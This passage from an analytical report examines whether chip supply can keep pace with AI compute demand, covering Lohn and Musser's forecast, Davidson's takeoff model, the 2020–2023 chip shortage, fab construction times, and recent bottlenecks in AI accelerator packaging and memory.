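Lohn and Musser then estimated the supply of chips. From Nvidia's sales and market share, they calculated that about 35 million accelerators went into data centres each year, and they assumed that each lasted three years. If the trend continued, a single training run would need all of these chips for three years by December 2025. They knew that 35 million was probably too high, because they had assumed that data centres accounted for the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost more. But a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year. They also expected technical problems, because large models have to be split across thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years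 at the latest, if it hadn't already.

These forecasters were right that the trend would break. Had it continued, a single training run would have cost as much as the US GDP. Spending on all AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, a small fraction of that amount. There would also have been too few chips. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, each able to perform about 10^15 operations per second. Even at full speed, all of them together would have needed more than two years to train the model that the trend predicted for that December.

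Lohn and Musser's estimate of chip supply was much too high, as they suspected. Epoch AI's later growth figures imply that the world had about 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022, roughly a fiftieth of the computing power Lohn and Musser had assumed. With growth as fast as 11.5-fold a year, correcting this error means the chips run out only a little over a year and a half earlier.

High costs and the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of chips probably slowed the trend in compute before a shortage of chips did. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had already used less compute than the trend implied. Lohn and Musser estimated that even a model with 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3, would need only 83,000 GPUs for a year. That would have been about 5 per cent of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2022.

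Lohn and Musser also advised policymakers to focus less on computing power and more on talented researchers, because they expected progress to depend increasingly on better algorithms. But hardware growth remained fast after the old trend broke. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with about 1.4-fold a year under Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance every two years.

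### How Davidson modelled supply

Davidson's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy separates the number of chips the world makes from the share that one developer can use. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the largest training run would need 10,000 times as much effective compute for the second as for the first. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so an algorithm that halves the computing needed for a task doubles effective compute.

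To estimate how quickly effective compute would grow, he built the Full Takeoff Model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* classes it as an endogenous growth model, meaning that technical progress depends on investment inside the model. Investment speeds up when important companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI, which Davidson assumes will happen once AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks. AI systems then also speed up research, but his assumptions before counting their help are:

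| Quantity | Davidson's assumption after the "wake up" |
|---|---|
| World production of computing chips | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | Grows about threefold a year, up to a cap |
| Spending on hardware research | Doubles about every 4 years |
| Computing per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Software efficiency | Doubles about every 2.2 years |
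| Delay before better chip designs count | 1 year |

The first figure is his estimate of how quickly factories can expand when money is no obstacle. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he bases it on a few rough comparisons. TSMC's revenue had grown by 15 to 34 per cent a year, depending on the period. Countries in the Second World War mostly increased munitions output by about 22 to 57 per cent a year. However, they could convert existing factories, and munitions are much simpler to make than chips. If the number of fabs doubled in the two to five years it takes to build one, it would grow by 15 to 42 per cent a year. He settled on about 25 per cent a year, and would be surprised by less than 11 or more than 49.

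Davidson describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Growth of 25 per cent a year seems a reasonable guess for total chip output, but it would be a poor forecast for AI chips alone, because their supply can grow much faster while they take production capacity from other products. He set aside the growth of the AI chip market because it probably came from displacing other chips. The surge in Bitcoin mining chips in 2018 also depended on switching capacity from other products.

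Davidson's model counts chips switched from other uses towards the second figure in the table, the share of the world's compute in the largest training run. Lohn estimated for him that the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year, or ten times that including phone processors and similar chips. Davidson thought one training run could realistically use at most a tenth of the total. The largest known run in July 2022 had used about 2 × 10^24 operations, so the largest run could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold without any new chips. He expected the remaining room for growth to fall to 10- to 100-fold by 2030 as developers used more of the existing supply.

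Even Davidson's own estimates of how fast a developer could use up this room differ. His full report suggests tenfold growth every two years, which means roughly tripling every year. But his summary gives a continuous growth rate of 72 per cent, equivalent to only doubling every year. His full range runs from tenfold in four years to a hundredfold in one. At the fast end, he imagines one buyer making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and using it for a training run 100 times larger than any before.

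This is close to Bostrom's idea that a project could buy more hardware. Like Grace, Davidson recognised that if developers have already scaled up their training runs before AI becomes very capable, they have little room left for a sudden jump. He noted that scaling up early would be a sure way to prevent such a jump, although it might also bring powerful AI sooner.

Davidson calculates that without any help from AI in research, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold once the share of chips reached its cap. Crossing the whole gap would take roughly eight years. When he includes AI's contribution and varies the assumptions in 10,000 simulations, the median falls to about three years. Neither the growth of chip production nor the hardware delay is among the seven assumptions he found most important for this result.

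### Is a one-year delay too short?

Davidson included the delay because a better chip design takes time to reach production. Sometimes a chipmaker has to upgrade a fab or build a new one first. He told a reader that one year is an average across improvements that need new fabs and those that don't.

Even a finished design for an existing production line takes around half a year to reach a working data centre. If a design that requires a new fab takes three years, the average is one year only if four out of five improvements need no new fab (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1). If half of them needed one, the average would be 1.75 years.

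The reader pointed out that the delay could be much longer if AI led to large, rapid improvements in chips, because new fabs need new machines and the companies that make those machines might first have to build factories of their own. Davidson agreed. He added that the model has no separate delay for producing the new chips in large numbers, but it does track the existing stock, so new chips take months or years to become a significant part of the total. He also agreed that longer delays would make software relatively more important than hardware.

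Davidson applies the one-year delay only to better chip designs. He assumes that the number of chips produced starts growing faster as soon as investors recognize AI's potential. That is plausible if fabs have spare capacity or can switch over from making other products, but by his own figures a new fab would take two to five years to build.

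## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 and the time needed to build a chip factory

In 2021, customers worldwide were short of chips and chipmakers spent more on new factories than ever before, yet the average wait for a chip kept growing until spring 2022. The shortage gave investors a reason to pay for more chip production, which Davidson assumed would be enough to speed it up right away. It is the best recent evidence of how much more the industry can make before new factories open.

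### How the shortage began

When the pandemic started, carmakers expected to sell fewer cars and cancelled their chip orders. People stuck at home bought laptops, and China's laptop exports rose 9.8 per cent in the first half of 2020. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, and carmakers had to wait behind electronics companies for chips, as Fortune (2021) describes. Daniel Nenni, founder of the chip forum SemiWiki, told the magazine that this was bad supply-chain management and not really a shortage.

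That helps explain why carmakers suffered so badly, but demand had also grown. In September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked chip producers and buyers about the shortage, and more than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that median demand for the chips buyers highlighted was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019, though phantom orders from worried buyers may have inflated that figure. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. The companies named fab capacity as the main bottleneck, though some also lacked materials or packaging.

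The worst shortages were in old kinds of chip, such as microcontrollers made at 40 to 250 nm and analogue chips made at up to 800 nm. Many of these chips cost very little, but a carmaker can't finish a car without them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. That is about $26,000 for each car not built, so carmakers would presumably have paid many times the normal price for the missing chips.

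With so little stock, any accident at a fab could stop factories elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the American chipmakers' trade body, lists several in its reply to the government's questions. A power failure in Texas in February 2021 shut down Samsung, NXP and Infineon plants. A month later, a fire stopped production lines for three months at Renesas, which had nearly 20 per cent of the world market for microcontrollers used in cars and other machines.

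### Longer waits, but hardly higher prices

The research firm Susquehanna calculates the average lead time for chips each month.

| Month | Average lead time (weeks) |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | 13.6 |
| December 2021 | 25.8 |
| May 2022 | 27.1 |
| August 2022 | 26.8 |
| October 2022 | 25.5 |

The first figure comes from fDi Intelligence, which misprints the unit as days. Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* (2022) gives the May 2022 peak in weeks. Older reports often give lower numbers for 2021 because Susquehanna later changed its method and revised its estimates, as SemiMedia's *Bloomberg* (2022) notes.

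Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* (2023) reports that the average lead time peaked at 36 weeks in January 2022 and was still 27 weeks a year later, nearly three times the level before the pandemic. Lead times therefore nearly quadrupled by Bain's figures but only doubled by Susquehanna's. Susquehanna's average is somewhat too low because it counts any wait over 52 weeks as 52, and FPGAs had reached that cap by June 2022.

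American producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components stayed relatively stable in the year to September 2021, while those for intermediate goods rose by over 21 per cent. *Semiconductor bottlenecks and prices* (2021), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, suggests that long-term contracts may have held chip prices down, and concludes that suppliers were rationing. The European Central Bank (2021) found that consumer prices for computers had begun to fall again by April, though it warned that price effects might come later. These averages can hide extreme prices for a few scarce parts, and the Commerce Department said it would investigate claims of unusually high prices.

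The shortage doesn't give a usable estimate of supply elasticity because suppliers rationed chips. If output grows by 14 per cent while prices barely move, dividing the output growth by the price change gives a very large elasticity, even though most fabs had little room to produce more. The growth in output alone is more informative.

### How much more the fabs produced

The industry sold a record 1.15 trillion chips in 2021, and its revenue rose by 26.2 per cent to $555.9 billion, according to Digital TV News' *Global semiconductor sales, units shipped at all-time highs in 2021* (2022). Revenue exaggerates the growth in output, because it also rises when chips get more expensive or customers choose better ones. The area of blank silicon wafers that suppliers shipped, a more physical measure, grew by 14 per cent, from 12,407 to 14,165 million square inches (SEMI, *Worldwide Silicon Wafer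 Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021*, 2022). Fabs may have stored some of those wafers, so even 14 per cent could be a little high as an estimate of growth in output.

Part of this growth came from running existing fabs harder. Chipmakers call a fab full when its machines are busy 80 per cent of the time, because the machines also need maintenance, repairs and upgrades. Average utilisation had been well above that since early 2019, and it stayed above 95 per cent from December 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022). A fab that goes from 80 to 95 per cent makes about 19 per cent more chips, but the industry gained less because its average was already above 80 per cent. The association had warned the government that such rates increase the risk of costly failures and can't last.

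Chipmakers also added capacity. In February 2022 the association projected a two-year increase of over 20 per cent, or 4 million wafers a month. Three months earlier it had counted only 545,000 extra wafers a month since early 2020 at fabs for integrated circuits, and about twice as many at fabs for simpler devices. These totals are hard to reconcile unless the association used different methods to convert wafer sizes. Even the higher figure means growth of about 10 per cent a year. Much of that growth must have come from projects started before the shortage or from extra machines in existing buildings, because a fab begun in 2021 could hardly have opened by January 2022.

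Capacity for older chips grew more slowly. SEMI (2022) expected capacity at fabs that use 200-millimetre wafers, mostly for older kinds of chip, to grow 21 per cent between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, or about 4 per cent a year. Chipmakers had little reason to build plants for cheap chips, because the plants might take many years to repay their cost. Even before the pandemic, buyers had trouble getting machines for older nodes. In 2022 SEMI asked chipmakers to supply toolmakers first, because the chip shortage was delaying chipmaking machines.

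The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Commerce Department wanted Congress to approve $52 billion in chip subsidies, so they had a motive to stress that only new factories could solve the shortage. But Susquehanna and Bain had no stake in the subsidies, and the lead times they reported also suggest that supply was not keeping up with demand.

The 14 per cent figure shows roughly how much total chip production rises in a year of very strong demand. In one respect, it is a pessimistic guide to how quickly the supply of AI chips can grow. In 2021 buyers wanted more of nearly every kind of chip, so fabs couldn't supply more to one group of customers without leaving less for another, whereas AI developers can outbid phone makers for wafers.

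### Why output couldn't jump

Making a finished wafer takes 400 to 1,400 steps. These include laying down a thin film, printing a pattern on it, etching away the exposed parts and cleaning the surface, and the fab repeats them for layer after layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives an average of about 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps in 12 weeks, each step takes about two hours on average, including the wait for the machine.

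Falan Yinug, the association's director of statistics, writes in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* that cutting the wafer and then packaging and testing the chips can take another six weeks, so a customer may wait up to 26 weeks even if the fab starts immediately. Before the shortage, the average lead time was 13.6 weeks, presumably because suppliers could fill many orders from stock or from wafers already in progress. When the stock ran out, customers had to wait for a place in the queue and then for the full manufacturing time.

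Running a fab harder makes the queues inside it longer. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait for a machine is proportional to

u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. This equals 4 at 80 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent, so wafers would wait nearly five times as long in exchange for 19 per cent more output. Real fabs schedule their wafers carefully and do better than that, but they can't avoid the trade-off.

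Customers couldn't easily move to a fab with idle machines either. Each manufacturer's process is different, so engineers first have to alter the chip's design, and sometimes license or replace parts of it that belong to the old manufacturer. The World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022) says this typically adds a year or more. An AI company that wanted to switch from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would have the same problem.

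### From shortage to glut

Chipmakers increased their spending much sooner than their output. They were on course to spend $148 billion on plants and equipment in 2021, 30 per cent more than the year before, and they announced 39 new factories that year. Most of the new capacity was due in 2023 or later.

Demand for phones and computers slowed in 2022, and lead times for chips began to fall. Christopher Rolland, Susquehanna's chip analyst, told fDi Intelligence that lead times fell mostly because demand weakened and to a lesser extent because supply increased. In November, the finance chief of Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, said such a quick turn from shortages to falling demand was almost unprecedented.

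Buyers had also been filling their warehouses. A company that wants to raise its stock from 5 days' use to 40 within a year has to order about 10 per cent more than it uses that year, since 35 extra days are about a tenth of a year. Once it has enough, the extra orders stop even if its sales are steady. SupplyChainBrain quoted an analyst who saw early signs in spring 2021 that the industry was shipping more than customers needed. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that in September 2022 Rolland thought the effects of over-ordering had yet to work through the system.

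Worldwide chip sales fell from $574.1 billion in 2022 to $526.8 billion in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). Intel had planned to spend at least $20 billion on new fabs in Ohio. In October 2022 it announced that it would cut costs by as much as $10 billion by 2025, and it later postponed the first Ohio fab to 2030 or beyond.

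The shortage lasted longer for some chips than for others. Makers of consumer electronics had too few chips for about two years, then far too many by late 2022. Carmakers waited longer. At the end of 2023, lead times had returned to their old level of under 16 weeks for eight groups of automotive chips but not for five others, and processors and controllers still took almost 22 weeks (TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times*). For most buyers, the shortage ended before a factory ordered in response could have made much difference.

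### How companies build a fab

A chipmaker first needs a site with as few earthquakes and as little vibration as possible. The largest fabs occupy hundreds of acres. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and an advanced one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The chipmaker also needs permits for construction, air pollution and waste, which can take 12 to 18 months for large American projects, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Singapore saves time by preparing plots with power and roads before any company asks for them.

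Builders then put up the shell, the building that will house the machines. The shell accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of a new fab, and most of the rest goes on equipment. Inside it they build the clean room, where fans constantly push air through filters because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The floor has to absorb vibration, and the space below it holds pumps and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. Few American builders have experience of this work, and they compete with other industries for skilled workers (McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*).

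The machines, of more than 50 types, arrive next. Transporting one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks. Technicians connect each machine to its supplies, align it and test it. To save time, a chipmaker can order the machines long before the clean room is ready and install them in one part of the building while construction continues in another.

During qualification, engineers send test wafers through the machines and adjust them until the chips work reliably. Customers usually want to test the chips themselves before they place large orders. Every complete attempt takes at least about 12 weeks, so engineers also test short sequences of steps separately, but some mistakes show up only in a finished chip.

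The first wafers from a new line usually contain many faulty chips. Engineers find the causes one at a time and remove them, which chipmakers call yield learning. If defects land on the wafer at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die in square centimetres, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. Large dies suffer far more from the same defects:

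| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

The processor die of a large AI accelerator measures about 8 square centimetres, so it is more likely to contain a defect than a smaller phone chip. Designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, which makes the usable yield higher than die area and defect density alone would suggest. Even so, a new fab could earn money with phone chips when it would still scrap most accelerators.

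Yinug estimates that it takes around 24 weeks to perfect a chip's production and raise its yield and volume. His figure is for chips in general, and a new fab with a new process and new staff probably needs longer.

### Construction times by country and decade

The best data on construction times come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET report covering about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest with an average of 584 days, followed by South Korea with 620, Taiwan with 654 and China with 701. The Americas averaged 736 days, and only Southeast Asia was slower, at 781.

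The averages for each decade show how far the United States has fallen behind. The number of new fabs is in brackets.

| Country | 1990 to 2000 | 2000 to 2010 | 2010 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 days (55) | – (43) | 918 days (22) |
| Taiwan | 610 days (27) | 703 days (30) | 642 days (27) |
| China | – (14) | 747 days (75) | 675 days (95) |

American fabs took 38 per cent longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s. VerWey blames this partly on permits, although his figures exclude time spent obtaining permits before construction began. Lack of practice may matter as much, since builders in China completed 95 fabs in the 2010s and builders in the United States completed 22. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also brought experience to many of the large Chinese fabs.

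Larger fabs don't seem to take much longer to build. China's 32 largest new fabs, each able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, slightly less than the world average for fabs of all sizes. A company that wants twice as much capacity can therefore build a bigger fab, or two at once, without necessarily waiting longer. But it would need twice as many machines and skilled workers, and VerWey's data come from decades in which nobody tried to double the world's capacity quickly.

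### Kumamoto and Arizona

TSMC built two fabs abroad at almost the same time, one in Kumamoto in southern Japan and one in Arizona.

| | Kumamoto | Arizona, first fab |
|---|---|---|
| Process nodes | 12 to 28 nm | 4 nm |
| Announcement | November 2021 | May 2020 |
| Start of construction | April 2022 | April 2021 |
| Volume production | December 2024 | Last quarter of 2024 |
| From start of construction | 32 months | About 43 months |
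| From announcement | 37 months | About 54 months |

TSMC's fab in Kumamoto opened in February 2024, only 22 months after construction began. Crews worked day and night, and the Japanese government paid a large part of the cost. TSMC reached volume production ten months later, by the end of 2024, as it had originally promised.

The Arizona project was slower, apparently because of delays in installing equipment rather than in constructing the building. The first machines arrived in December 2022, about 20 months after construction started. In July 2023 TSMC postponed volume production from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked enough skilled workers to install such advanced equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began shortly before 2025, nearly two years after the first machines arrived.

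The two fabs use different technology, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of location. The Kumamoto fab uses processes that TSMC had run in Taiwan for years and that need no EUV machines, whereas the Arizona fab uses one of TSMC's most advanced processes. Other evidence suggests that location matters too. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, says that one takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, because American permits take longer and crews there don't work around the clock (Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*).

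Even the fast Kumamoto project took much longer than VerWey's Japanese average of 584 days, or 19 months, probably because he counts only until production begins, and a fab can make its first saleable wafers many months before it produces in volume. The same difference explains most of the disagreement about how long a fab takes. The Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate of 18 to 24 months is close to VerWey's average and probably covers the same stages. Estimates of three to five years run from the decision to build until the fab produces in volume. McKinsey's *Strategies to lead in the semiconductor world* gives more than three years for a new facility.

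Adding up the stages gives a similar range of roughly 31 to 60 months, or about two and a half to five years. This assumes 6 to 18 months for design and permits, 19 to 30 months from the start of construction to first production, and another 6 to 12 months to reach high output. TSMC needed just over three years in Kumamoto and about four and a half in Arizona.

A buyer with unlimited money could shorten some of these stages by paying for night shifts and buying machines before the shell is finished, and a government could waive permits. If all of that worked, a company with experienced builders might get from decision to volume production in about two years. Money helps less at the end of the project, because engineers still have to wait about three months or more for each wafer to be finished.

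Chipmakers save the most time by having space ready. McKinsey says that a significant expansion often takes a year, compared with more than three years for a new facility, so a chipmaker with an empty clean room could respond to a jump in AI demand much sooner than one with only a plot of land. An empty shell alone may not be enough. Intel left its Fab 42 in Arizona unfinished in 2014, and the factory didn't begin full operation until 2020, more than three years after Intel decided to complete it.

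## AI chips since 2023: packaging, memory and the switching of production

TSMC took 37 months to bring its Kumamoto fab from announcement to volume production. In about the same time, from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, the world's AI compute grew roughly thirtyfold, from about 600,000 H100-equivalents to about 20 million. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost all of those chips must have come from production lines that already existed or were under construction, not from fabs that companies decided to build because of ChatGPT. The tightest limits were in packaging and memory.

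### How much output has grown

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so its accounts are the best public record of the boom. Its data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, which made up 11 to 25 per cent of the total in the years to January 2025.

| Period | Nvidia's data-centre revenue per quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | 3.8 (average) |
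| February 2023 to January 2024 | 11.9 (average) |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 28.8 (average) |
| August to October 2025 | 51.2 |
| May to July 2026 | 89.0 |
| August to October 2026 | 107.6 |

The averages are based on yearly totals collected by Epoch AI. The quarterly figures come from NVIDIA (2025), NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

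Rubin, in its first quarter of production shipments, brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. Nvidia's other data-centre revenue fell slightly from the quarter before. The company forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12 per cent more than in the latest quarter. But the forecast quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 per cent.

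Epoch AI estimates sales for each model separately, which shows how much of the early growth came from more chips, better chips and higher prices:

| Quarter | AI chips sold by Nvidia | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Average power per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | 0.44 | $32,600 |
| October to December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | 0.96 | $25,400 |
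| July to September 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 | $27,700 |

In the year after ChatGPT's release, the number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter grew 2.7-fold. The average chip was also 2.2 times as powerful, so the total computing power sold per quarter grew 5.8-fold. The average price of a chip rose from about $14,000 to about $25,000, but the price per unit of computing power fell by about a fifth. These prices are rough because Epoch AI uses one typical price for each chip model, which leaves out any premium paid by buyers who urgently needed chips.

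The growth in 2023 somewhat overstates how fast supply can respond. Part of that growth was a recovery from an earlier fall in sales. Nvidia sold 226,000 AI chips in the second quarter of 2022, sold fewer at the end of that year, and didn't pass 226,000 again until the second quarter of 2023. The H100 was also already in production when ChatGPT appeared. If demand had jumped in a year with no new chip ready, the supply of chips would still have grown, but computing power would have grown much less.

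Over the next nine months, all the growth came from selling more chips. The average chip got weaker, because Nvidia sold many H20s, which it had slowed down to meet American export rules for China. Sales of the H100 and the H200, which has the same processor die and more memory, rose 87 per cent, from 422,000 to 791,000 a quarter. This is perhaps the clearest evidence of how quickly companies can make more of an existing accelerator when they can sell all they make. Epoch AI says the individual estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, but errors that affect every quarter alike would not change the growth rates.

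Higher prices for the same computing power probably explain little of the more recent growth either. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter was 2.1 times that of a year earlier, while the computing power that all designers add each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different companies, but it suggests that revenue now grows more slowly than hardware output, whereas in the shortage of 2021 it grew faster. Google's output has also grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, compared with Nvidia's sales of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the whole of 2023.

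### Wafers that would have become other chips

AI accelerators are large chips, but making them takes few wafers. A standard wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, and an H100 die covers about eight. If each wafer yields 50 working dies after losses to the curved edge and defects, a million H100s need 20,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs finished about 2.5 million wafers on the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes in 2024, so a million H100s would have used less than 1 per cent of them.

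TSMC makes the H100 with a version of its 5 nm process, which it introduced in 2020, mainly for phone processors. By 2023 it had several years of experience with the process and many working production lines. Apple, its biggest phone customer, started moving to the 3 nm node that autumn, which presumably left room on the older lines. TSMC could therefore raise H100 production by running more wafers through machines it already had, using a different set of masks.

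| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished on 3 nm and 5 nm nodes, worldwide | – | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | – |
| CoWoS capacity at the end of the year (wafers a month) | 13,000 to 16,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 90,000 to 110,000 |
| Sales of high-bandwidth memory | – | $18 billion | $35 billion | – |

All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculated the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm, and then adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. If TSMC raised its prices in 2025, the true growth was smaller than the 50 per cent in the table. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated slightly fewer 3 nm wafers than Epoch AI did in every quarter of 2025. The packaging figures come from industry reports, and the one for 2026 is partly a forecast.

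At 50 good dies per wafer, the 3.8 million AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2024 would have needed about 80,000 wafers, or 3 per cent of the supply. For chips sold in 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used about 12 per cent of the wafer supply, or around 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers counted by Epoch AI, but over 90 per cent of the packaging and HBM.

In theory that left room for eight times as many AI dies, but nobody could use all of it, because AI servers also contain ordinary processors and networking chips, many of them made on the same nodes, and phone makers have contracts. Tripling their share from 12 to 36 per cent would still give AI designers three times as many dies from the same fabs, a large increase for a year or two.

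Normal growth in AI chip production is also using up the capacity that could be switched to it. If the number of wafers needed for AI chips doubles every year while total output of advanced wafers grows by 25 per cent, AI's share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, from 12 per cent in 2025 to 19 per cent in 2026, 31 per cent in 2027 and 49 per cent in 2028. From then on, switching could at most double the supply of AI dies, and doing so would leave no advanced wafers for other products.

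The move to newer nodes further reduces the room for growth. AMD's MI350, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Nvidia's Rubin all use 3 nm dies. The world made about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, compared with 2.4 million at 5 nm. If all AI chips made that year had needed 3 nm wafers, they would have taken about 30 per cent of the supply, leaving room for roughly threefold growth instead of eightfold. Phone makers also want 3 nm wafers for their best models. However, 3 nm output rose from an estimated 80,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 445,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as TSMC filled fabs it had planned years earlier.

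A buyer who needs chips quickly could also order older accelerators. Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, is made on the 5 nm family of processes, so the two don't compete for the same chip production lines. Blackwell does less computing per watt, which matters where electricity is short, but its design is finished and its production runs smoothly. Making both generations at full speed would be the obvious response to a sudden jump in demand, if there were enough packaging and memory for both.

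### Packaging, the first bottleneck

In 2023 there wasn't enough packaging capacity for even one generation of AI chips. In a CoWoS package, the dies and memory sit on an interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring. TSMC makes the interposers on separate wafers, so analysts also count packaging capacity in wafers. Few products needed CoWoS until the AI boom.

TSMC expanded CoWoS much faster than anyone can expand a fab. Monthly capacity, taken at the midpoint of each range, grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and almost doubled in 2025. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the circuits on a processor, so packaging lines need fewer steps and no EUV machines. They can also go into buildings unsuitable for an advanced fab. In 2024, TSMC bought a former display factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux to use for packaging.

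Nvidia's chip sales grew about as fast as TSMC's packaging capacity. Between the end of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, the number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter grew by a factor of 2.3. If TSMC added capacity at a steady rate during 2024, its CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of about 2.2 over the same nine months. This match is what one would expect if packaging was the bottleneck, though it could be partly coincidence, because other companies also use CoWoS and the packages differ in size.

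Expansion has slowed in percentage terms because the base is larger. Each year TSMC is adding capacity for about 30,000 more wafers a month, which meant growth of almost 90 per cent in 2025 but only about 40 per cent in 2026. Average capacity over the whole of 2026 is about 60 per cent higher than in 2025. For the total computing power of new chips to grow 2.5-fold, each packaged wafer would have to provide about 1.6 times as much computing power, which is probably achievable with new designs.

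Other packaging companies can take over some of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia announced an advanced packaging partnership with SPIL in November 2026 and also has an agreement with Amkor. So far these companies have done only a small part of the work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at close to 90 per cent and measures the market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal companies score 5,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, scores 4,174.

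A market with a high score can still grow quickly, as CoWoS shows. A single supplier convinced of the demand can multiply its capacity within two years, but buyers who find its plans too cautious have almost no other supplier to turn to.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, with vertical wires running through it. Stacking needs additional equipment, and customers have to approve each new version, but memory companies can make the dies in their existing fabs.

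Switching production to HBM let its sales grow quickly. HBM's share of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue rose from 30 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 40 per cent in the fourth. Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its quarter to February 2025 and was close to $2 billion two quarters later. Epoch AI estimates that the whole HBM market grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, though it has more confidence in the yearly totals than in any single quarter. These figures measure revenue, so they include price increases as well as growth in output.

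When memory makers switch production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), other buyers lose more memory than AI companies gain. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. If the industry moves 10 of every 100 memory wafers to HBM, the supply of ordinary memory falls by 10 per cent, but the new HBM holds only about 3 per cent as much data as the industry's previous output. When TSMC makes an accelerator die instead of phone processors, by contrast, the phone makers lose about as much silicon area as the AI company gains.

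By late 2025 this had raised memory prices for other buyers. Memory modules for desktop PCs cost two to four times as much at the end of the year as in the summer. In December Micron announced that it would drop Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to serve larger customers in faster-growing markets. Phone and laptop makers had to raise prices or fit less memory, and the cheapest models were affected most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.

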